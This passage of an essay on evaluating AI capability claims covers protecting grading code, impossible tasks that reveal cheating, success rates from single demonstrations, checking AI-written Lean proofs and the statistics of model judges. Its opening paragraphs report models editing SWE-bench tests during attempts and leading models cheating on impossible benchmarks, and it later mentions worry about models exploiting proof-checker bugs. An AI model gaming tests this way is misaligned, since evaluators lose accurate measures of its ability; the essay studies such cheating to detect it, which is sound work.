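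People should also read the grading code, finalise it before the test starts and keep it where the model can't change it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that SWE-bench Verified typically restores its original tests before scoring, and that several models that edited those tests during their attempts gained nothing by it. If somebody finds a bug after the test has begun, they should correct it and rescore every attempt by every model, including the passes. This prevents the one-sided debugging that raised a score from 58 to 64.

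Evaluators can measure how well reviewers check a test by planting faults in it. Suppose they hide 20 faults in the test software, and the reviewers, human or model, find 16 of them along with eight genuine faults. The reviewers caught 80% of the planted faults, so there were probably about ten genuine ones, of which about two remain. This estimate is too low if genuine faults are harder to spot than planted ones.

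Evaluators can also include tasks that no model can pass honestly. NIST's *Background* describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, where a pass is a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Outsiders can catch mistakes that a developer has stopped noticing. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Opus 4.6 on reasoning puzzles that it keeps hidden from developers. Published transcripts also help. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and they had not.

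An outsider who reruns the developer's grading program will reproduce any mistakes in it. To catch them, somebody has to write a second program from the rules of the task, without copying the first. That takes time, and Mowshowitz complains that outside testers get only days with a new model.

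## What does one demonstrated success prove?

The AI results that make the news are usually single successes, such as proving a famous theorem or breaking an encryption scheme. One genuine success refutes the claim that AI can't do the task at all. It doesn't show how often the system succeeds, what a success costs or how much of the work people did.

### Counting the tries

Suppose a system has the same probability p of succeeding on every try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

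1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds on 2% of tries will therefore succeed at least once in 200 tries about 98% of the time.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a developer announces a success without giving the number of tries, readers can't tell whether the system succeeds 20% of the time or 2% of the time. Even if the developer announced in advance that it would try only once, a success would rule out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

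A single failure is equally weak evidence in the other direction, since it rules out only success rates above 95%. If n tries all fail, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is about 3/n, or 1% after 300 straight failures. For a dangerous ability, even a 1% success rate is a concern, because someone who tried 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

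The bound also holds only for the prompts and tools that the evaluators used. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that had gone unproven for more than 50 years. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the model only had to be told not to give up. Hundreds of failures with a prompt that let the model stop early would not have shown that it could not find the proof.

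Help from tools changes what a success proves. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra aids. If an earlier model had finished the game with a navigation aid, that would have shown what the model and the aid could do together.

The formula is too optimistic when some tasks are much harder than others. GPT-6 Astra averaged 88% per attempt on SRE-Bench and solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts. If it had had an 88% chance on every task, it would have solved 99.98%. It left about 40 times as many tasks unsolved as the formula predicts, presumably because a few were especially hard for it. Similarly, a system that averages 2% might solve a few problems nearly every time and the rest never, in which case 200 attempts at one of the rest would all fail.

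### Choosing among the attempts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers covering 372 major open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. Without that figure, nobody could estimate the AI's success rate from the release, however many theorems it contained.

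The same applies to model time. OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). If they also spent an average of three hours on each problem they failed to solve, the total comes to more than 30 hours per solved problem.

A low success rate does little harm when a computer can check the answers and people can discard the bad ones, as with mathematical proofs or hospital timetables that only have to satisfy staffing rules. A two-year research plan is different, because an expert or a model judge has to assess it. Suppose a model writes 200 plans, of which 4 are sound, and a judge approves 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones. On average the judge will approve 3.6 sound plans and 19.6 unsound ones, so only about 16% of the approved plans will be sound. The model can write a sound plan,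 but someone who picks an approved plan to carry out will probably pick an unsound one.

Choosing the best of several scores also raises the result. For many dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported the highest score among several "snapshots" of the model saved during training. If five snapshots would each average 50%, but chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the five scores will average about 53.5%. Reporting the highest score is a sensible precaution when the question is whether a model might be dangerous, but it would exaggerate the model's ability in a comparison with human experts.

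Opus 4.6 also achieved a 427-fold speed-up of low-level routines, of the kind that AI training depends on, using an experimental scaffold (another word for a harness). This was more than double its result with Anthropic's standard setup. Timing a program is a reliable check, although Anthropic ran this one itself. The result shows that the standard setup had understated what the model could do. But the best speed-up on one task doesn't show what the model would typically achieve, or whether the scaffold would help with other research work.

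### The proof of VP ≠ VNP

In mathematics, a single success can be almost beyond doubt. An n-by-n matrix, or square table of numbers, has a determinant and a permanent. Both combine the same products, one for each way of picking n numbers with one in every row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. This small difference seems to make the permanent vastly harder to compute. A computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

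On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound on the number of steps:

at least 2^(c (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0 and all large n

Any fixed power n^d equals 2^(d log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log n, so the number of steps exceeds every fixed power of n once the matrix is large enough. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

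The paper's size makes it hard for people to check. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes 70 pages of argument and roughly 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a proof checker. An internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and produced the code, and Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it.

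Lean had checked the proof, however. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips obvious steps, whereas Lean requires every step. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the ones before. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a proof by a related AI model gets no advantage. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) considers this certification considerably stronger than what journals normally require.

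Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He won't say he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He is right that accepting a Lean check is different from understanding a proof, but Lean is much easier to check than a model judge, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun it and should get the same answer.

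The best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2^n steps, far more than the new lower bound, so the number of steps actually needed could lie anywhere between the two. The proof also doesn't settle whether P = NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity points out that additions and multiplications could be much weaker than the logical operations of ordinary computers, so a limit on what they can compute need not apply to ordinary computers.

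The proof refutes the claim that AI cannot solve a central problem in complexity theory. A fluke is less likely because two companies succeeded within hours of each other, but the proofs don't show how many attempts either company made or how many comparable problems its models failed to solve.

### Does the formal statement say what the paper says?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural-looking Lean version is false, and so can't be proved, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mistakenly writing a statement that is easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because a model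 might prove it and seem to have solved the original problem.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. The gap can also be smaller. OpenAI's October 2026 refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow some searches must be, contains a new algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean proof guarantees a slightly lower speed for this algorithm than the paper does.

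Checking a statement can take a long time because people also have to check the definitions behind it. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

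A Lean proof can also be right when the accompanying paper is wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, and argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A model that translates a flawed argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem is still true and the model has still proved it, but the Lean proof doesn't show that the model wrote a sound paper.

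### Axioms and software bugs

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site ran four tests from the Xena post on its own 26 Lean files. The code had to match the claim in the text, compile without errors, rely on no undeclared axioms and pass a kernel other than Lean's own. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

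Axioms matter because Lean accepts them without proof. A package called *p_ne_np* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP. Its code has no gaps, but it adds two axioms, and if either is false, the proof establishes nothing about P and NP. Another author has posted a Lean-checked proof that P = NP. Lean accepted both proofs, so at least one must rest on a false assumption or a faulty statement.

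The kernel itself can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people began to worry a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He hasn't seen a model do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers recommend running large proofs through several separately written kernels, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them.

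The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI produced in November 2026, shows how thorough these checks can be. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof. He ran the checks with Claude Code, so a model related to the one that produced the proof helped to check it. This is not a serious weakness, because the kernels determined whether the proof was valid, and other people can run the same kernels.

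Checking a formal proof may take unusual hardware. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Is the result new, and who found it?

A model that produces a valid proof may have found it in the literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. The model had succeeded at searching the literature, which is useful, but it had not solved the problems. Lean would not have caught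 the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

Only people who know a field well, helped by a thorough search, can judge whether a result is new, and they may need AI to read it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years working towards a proof of the unique games conjecture when OpenAI released one in October 2026. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes messages in *The Mathocalypse* in which she called the paper impossible to read without AI help and described asking Astra to assemble some of its key claims from different pages. This is a reasonable way to study a proof that Lean has checked, but a riskier way to judge how original its ideas are, because the reader may be relying on AI to explain work that AI produced.

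Deciding who contributed what can be harder still. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. But Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made and about his interactions with OpenAI. Their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. The 88 hours don't include the time people spent finding a promising approach. To support a claim that AI can solve such a problem unaided, OpenAI would have to show what its agents knew at the start and what help they got after that.

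Some researchers clearly describe how they and the AI divided the work. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, with minimal human intellectual input, and that they had then verified and simplified the work. This is their own account, but it is fairly credible because researchers usually have a reason to overstate their own share.

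### A broken signature scheme and some new proteins

Outside mathematics, other kinds of evidence have to replace the proof checker. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Halving the strength of a scheme meant to take 2^128 steps to break would reduce the number of steps to 2^64.

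HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They understood the scheme better than almost anyone and had strong reason to defend it, so their withdrawal is stronger evidence than praise from Anthropic's staff would have been. Anthropic reported that the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage. The attack proves that a model and a researcher together could find a weakness that expert reviewers had missed. It doesn't show what the model would have found alone, or how often it would succeed against other schemes. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack didn't break a system in use.

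OpenAI's protein-design results come closer to giving a success rate. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reported laboratory evidence across five targets that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound as intended. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of reporting by *Nature*. The laboratory measured binding directly, so neither a model nor an expert had to judge whether a design looked promising. But specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% describes the combined system. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, which has to be safe and effective in patients.

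Counting targets instead of designs makes the same success rate look much higher. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, testing 20 designs for a target gives a 90% chance that at least one will bind. Anthropic counted targets when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had produced strong drug-design candidates for 9 of 14 proteins. Comparing that 64% with OpenAI's 11% requires knowing how many designs Anthropic tested for each protein and what it counted as strong. Determining whether the models design proteins better than people do would also require a human baseline.

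## How many human judgements are needed?

Estimating a success rate takes many scored attempts. Where no proof checker or laboratory test can score them, experts have to, and they may grade a few hundred in the time a model judge grades many thousands. A few hundred expert verdicts leave a wide margin of error, but the judge's verdicts may share a bias. Evaluators can combine the two by using the expert verdicts to measure the judge's errors. The combined estimate is trustworthy, but this method reduces the number of expert verdicts needed by less than most people would expect.

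### Prediction-powered inference

The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose a model has made 10,400 hospital timetables. The judge passes or fails all of them. Evaluators then draw 400 at random, and experts grade those as well. For each of the 400, the evaluators subtract the judge's score from the experts' score, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The average difference estimates how far the judge's scores are too low or too high. They add it to the judge's average on the other 10,000:

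estimate = judge's mean score on the 10,000 + mean of (expert score − judge score) on the 400

Say the judge passes 76% of the 10,000. Among the 400, it passes 75% and the experts pass 79%, so the judge is 4 points too strict and the estimate for all 10,000 is 80%. That is a point higher than the experts' 79% because the judge's scores suggest that the 400 timetables were slightly worse than the rest.

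The method works even if the judge is biased. If it favours its own model family, for example, the favouritism shows up in the 400 differences and the correction removes it. But the evaluators must choose the 400 timetables at random. If they sent the experts only doubtful-looking timetables, the correction would reflect the judge's errors on those alone. The method also assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct, though they are sometimes wrong.

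A judge that makes many errors adds noise, so a later version gives its scores an adjustable weight, λ:

tuned estimate = experts' mean score + λ × (judge's mean on the 10,000 − judge's mean on the 400)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the experts' verdicts alone.

### The factor-of-two limit

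Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert verdicts such methods can save. They compare the number of expert verdicts in a combined study with the number that experts working alone would need for the same precision. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores on the same answers, the saving is limited:

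saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A judge with ρ² = 0.8 could reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by a factor of up to five. The reduction approaches this limit as the judge grades more answers. For pass-or-fail scores, no other unbiased method does better, as long as evaluators randomly choose which answers the experts grade and don't model the individual questions.

Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the saving factor is at most 2. A study that needs 400 expert verdicts without a judge still needs at least 200 with such a judge.

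Counting the judge's mistakes shows why. Suppose 20 of 100 timetables are bad and the judge agrees with the experts on at most 80, so it makes at least 20 mistakes. If it catches 12 of the bad timetables, it misses 8, and at least 12 of its mistakes must be good timetables that it rejected. However many it catches, it wrongly rejects at least as many, so at least half of its rejections are wrong. For pass-or-fail scores, ρ² is the product of two differences:

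ρ² = (failure rate among rejected answers − failure rate among accepted answers) × (rejection rate for bad answers − rejection rate for good answers)

For any judge that does better than chance, both differences are positive. The first is at most one half, because at least half of the rejected answers are good, and the second is at most 1, so their product is at most one half. The product gets close to one half only when the model hardly ever fails. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, the same calculation gives a maximum ρ² of 0.375 and a saving factor of 1.6.

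The theorem's condition is common when evaluators test the newest models, which are often better than any available judge. It also becomes harder to avoid as models improve. If a model succeeds 95% of the time, a judge has to agree with the experts on more than 95% of the model's answers to avoid it.

Dorner and colleagues also checked the limit on real benchmarks. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for every model. On the knowledge test MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far lower. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saved somewhat more human judgements, but the factor was still below 2 when they judged a stronger model. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge, including poorly instructed crowdworkers.

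### Why high agreement is not enough

Evaluators often justify a model judge by its rate of agreement with people, which can be high even when the judge's verdicts carry no information. If a model succeeds 95% of the time and a judge passes a random 95% of its answers, the judge will agree with the experts about 90% of the time. The judge's average score will also be right, but ρ² is zero, so the judge doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed. The evaluators can't know that the average is right until experts check it.

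Agreement with experts is also weak evidence that a judge ranks models correctly. If a judge agrees with the experts on 85% of answers, its scores can be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so to rank them the judge would need to agree with the experts on more than 99% of each model's answers.

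A judge can even rank models that are better than itself in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of a test's 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and marks a model's answer correct if it matches its own. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the 80 right and 10 more. The judge gives A 95 and B 90, because it marks each model wrong on the extra questions that model got right.

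| Model | Correct answers | Answers the judge marks correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 90 | 90 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 80 |

A model loses a mark each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes. Expert verdicts can repair these scores, but in this situation the judge can raise the value of each verdict by at most 12.5%. In practice the damage is usually less complete. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, judge ten leading models, and it scrambled their order badly without fully reversing it. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random kept the order almost intact.

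*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how a small bias in models' scores can produce a false discovery. Six models scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics. On a sample that people had also scored, agreement beyond chance was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had slightly overrated one topic and underrated another, and there were enough scores to make this bias statistically significant. After correction with prediction-powered inference, using 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

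In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, such false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. A likely reason is that a less consistent judge makes more random errors, which hide its bias.

### A worked example

Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge's verdicts would on average be:

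| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 good answers | 68 | 12 |
| 20 bad answers | 8 | 12 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 68 + 12 = 80 answers, so it meets the theorem's condition exactly. It accepts 76 answers, so its raw score for the model is 4 points too low.

Half of the rejected answers are bad, compared with 8 of the 76 accepted ones (10.5%), a difference of 0.395. The judge rejects 60% of bad answers and 15% of good ones, a difference of 0.45. Multiplying the two differences gives a ρ² of about 0.18, which corresponds to a saving factor of about 1.22.

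If the judge could grade unlimited answers, 400 expert verdicts combined with its grades would therefore give an estimate as precise as about 486 expert verdicts alone. The 95% margin of error would shrink from 3.9 percentage points to 3.6. If the judge grades 10,000 other answers, the estimate is as precise as one from about 482 expert verdicts, so having it grade more would add almost no precision.

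The best value of the weight λ here is about 0.39, so the judge's scores should count for much less than in the original method, which sets λ to 1. At that setting, the judge's errors add more noise than its verdicts remove, and 400 expert verdicts give an estimate only as precise as about 323 would give without the judge.

### Correcting from the judge's error rates

Another method uses the experts' verdicts to estimate how often the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones, then works backwards from its raw score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

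estimated success rate = (judge's raw score + rejection rate for bad answers − 1) / (acceptance rate for good answers + rejection rate for bad answers − 1)

In the worked example, this gives (0.76 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.80, the right answer. But the evaluators have to estimate both rates, and small errors in those estimates become large errors in the result. The table compares the methods on this example, assuming 400 randomly chosen expert verdicts and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

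| Method | Expert verdicts that would be as precise on their own | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 400 | ±3.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 323 | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 486 | ±3.6 points |
| Correction from error rates | 86 | ±8.4 points |

The last method does badly because it uses the experts' verdicts only to learn about the judge. It ignores that the experts passed about 80% of a random sample, which is already a good estimate of the success rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even untuned prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method. It also shows that for pass-or-fail scores the tuned version is as precise as possible.

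Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. With the error-rate correction, none, including Claude Opus 4.6, beat using the same number of human votes directly. GPT-4.1-mini beat human votes on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier. Their condition implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right about 89% of the time to break even on a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

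The error-rate method's one real advantage is that evaluators can sometimes reuse old expert verdicts. Suppose they measured the judge on an earlier model that succeeded half the time. The judge would have accepted 62.5% of that model's answers, 12.5 points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 12.5 points from the new model's raw score of 76% and give 63.5%, while the error-rate formula would still give the true rate of 80%.

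Expert verdicts on one model's plans can be reused for another model only if the judge's error rates are the same for both. They may not be, because a stronger model's bad plans are probably harder to recognise than a weaker model's. Collecting new expert verdicts for each new model is safer.

Sometimes evaluators need to know only whether a failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that takes account of uncertainty about the judge. They also derived when it is more likely to certify a good model than a test using the experts alone. Let α be the limit, R the true failure rate, t the share of bad answers the judge rejects and f the share of good answers it rejects. With large samples, the judge helps if:

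(t − f)² > [α² t(1 − t)/R + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

For a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, the judge in the worked example fails clearly, with 0.20 on the left and 1.03 on the right. A judge that rejected 90% of bad answers and only 5% of good ones would pass, with 0.72 on the left and 0.38 on the right. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered tests usually detected good models more often than their own test did. They still prefer their test because evaluators can use it to see what is wrong with a judge. If they had known the judge's exact error rates, their test would have beaten every practical method they tried.

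### When a judge can save more

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could reduce the number of human judgements needed by up to a factor of 20. At the extreme, a program can check a timetable against staffing rules without error, so the experts need not grade that part at all.

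A reference answer can also make judging easier. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, once they had the correct answer to compare with. But models don't always follow the reference, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures that come from the judge's own knowledge. Somebody also has to write the references, which is practical for factual questions, but a two-year research plan has no single correct version.

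Developers can train a specialised judge where they have plenty of graded examples. A hospital with years of records on how its timetables worked out might have enough, but few organisations have comparable records for research plans. A judge can also replace more human judgements when it is stronger than the model under test. This helps with evaluating cheap models that companies choose for routine work, but not with testing a claim that the best model beats experts.

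Evaluators can also divide the answers into groups and send the experts more answers from the groups that the judge handles badly. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 expert verdicts, the evaluators need 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 if they sample both groups at the same rate. Kim found that this method saved up to 12.9% compared with equal rates when the judge was very good on one group and very poor on the other, but barely 2% when the groups were more similar.

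A judge that is weaker overall might also be stronger than the model on some subjects and so escape the limit there. Dorner and colleagues looked for this in MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject. Even when Claude, the stronger model, judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further, offering a method for deciding whether an expensive verdict on each answer is worth its cost. The method requires a way to predict where the judge will be wrong. A judge that misses the same errors as the planner may seem most reliable on the plans that experts should check.

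### Planning the size of a study

Before collecting any verdicts, evaluators can estimate how much a judge will help. Arawjo gives a formula that allows for a limited number of answers:

effective expert verdicts = expert verdicts / (1 − ρ² × (1 − expert verdicts / all answers))

Kim instead starts from the precision a study needs and calculates how many expert verdicts that requires. If experts alone would need n verdicts, a combined study needs at least n × (1 − ρ²), however many answers the judge grades. In Kim's example, n is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, so the minimum is 60. With 2,000 answers graded by the judge, 65 expert verdicts are enough. But ρ² can't be as high as 0.7 if the judge is no more accurate than the model, and the minimum would then be at least 100.

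The next table applies the same rule to a model that succeeds 80% of the time. It assumes unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best λ.

| 95% margin of error | Experts alone | With the judge from the worked example | With the best judge that is no more accurate than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 246 | 202 | 154 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 562 | 427 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 5,055 | 3,842 |

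The number of verdicts needed depends far more on the precision evaluators want than on the judge, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many verdicts. Comparing a model with human planners takes about four times as many verdicts in total as measuring one success rate with the same margin of error, because experts have to grade both sets of plans and both rates are uncertain. Fewer are needed if the model and the people plan the same weeks, since an unusually difficult week then affects both.

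Evaluators rarely know ρ² and have to estimate it from a pilot study or earlier work with a similar judge. Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 but not when it is below 0.2. By that rule, a hospital should reject the judge in the worked example, even though that judge agrees with the experts 80% of the time.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human verdicts for each model or condition in a comparison, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. Tuning the judge's prompt on these verdicts would make the correction too small, just as tuning a model's prompt on the test questions inflates its score.

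Deciding whether a judge is good enough to replace a human annotator can take fewer items than measuring a success rate precisely. Across 20 datasets, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that models that passed its replacement test with 300 items usually passed with about 100, and that three human annotations per item were enough. More items were needed where annotators often disagreed, as experts reading research plans might. Combining several judges may raise ρ², though *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that larger panels also use more of the human verdicts.

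### When no amount of data reveals the bias

Some evaluators try to remove a judge's bias without any expert verdicts. They let the judge compare many pairs of answers, record a feature such as length, and fit a model in which the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability:

σ(quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B) + position effect)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The number c is meant to measure how much the judge favors longer answers for their length alone, and the position effect measures any preference for the answer shown first.

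*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the comparisons contain no information about c, the effect of length on the judge's choices. For any number k, adding k times each answer's length to its quality and subtracting k from c leaves every probability the same. If long plans keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favour long plans, and the data fit both explanations equally well. In 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, no value of c fitted better than any other, and this remained true with 26 times as many comparisons. Evaluators can measure the position effect, however, because they can show the judge the same pair in both orders.

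Software that reports a "debiased" score must therefore assume something, usually that length and quality are unrelated. In controlled tests where this was true, the correction helped five cheap judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers, while most of the leading judges found them all without it. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries were better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

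Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to get the missing information. One is to collect a few trusted comparisons, from people or a much stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule led to no wrongly applied corrections in 6,000 trials. The trials reused the same 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

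The other way is to write the same content in a short version and a long one. Any preference between the two must then come from the writing, so evaluators can estimate c from the judge's verdicts, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise. Evaluators could do this with hospital plans to test whether a judge rewards length.

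## When can expert judgement serve as ground truth?

Every method for correcting a model judge with expert verdicts assumes the verdicts are right. That is a strong assumption, because experts disagree with one another and make mistakes even in answer keys they have had time to check.

### Five kinds of ground truth

The table ranks the main kinds of ground truth by how much they rest on opinion, from least to most.

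| Kind of ground truth | Where opinion comes in | Example from hospital scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether the formal statement matches the claim | A proof that no timetable could fit in more operations under the given rules |
| Measured outcome | What to measure, and for how long | The number of operations cancelled that week |
| Agreed answer key | Writing and checking the key | A list, made in advance, of the rules that each test timetable breaks |
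| Expert verdict | Every score | An experienced scheduler's rating of a timetable |
| Lay preference | Every score, from people without relevant training | Patients' choice between two timetables |

Evidence that relies less on opinion is not always more useful. A hospital may learn more from a scheduler's opinion of its real week than from a proof about a simplified one.

Nobody has to know the answer beforehand to check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. To pass, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, counts 17 solved since, with or without AI. The benchmark has no answer key that could be wrong, but Bloom still had to judge which problems were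 interesting and hard enough to include.

A two-year research plan has no proof or answer key, so evaluators who can't wait for the outcome need expert verdicts. Those verdicts are usable if the experts agree with each other, can tell good plans of that kind from bad ones, and turn out to be right once the outcomes are known.

### Agreement is not enough

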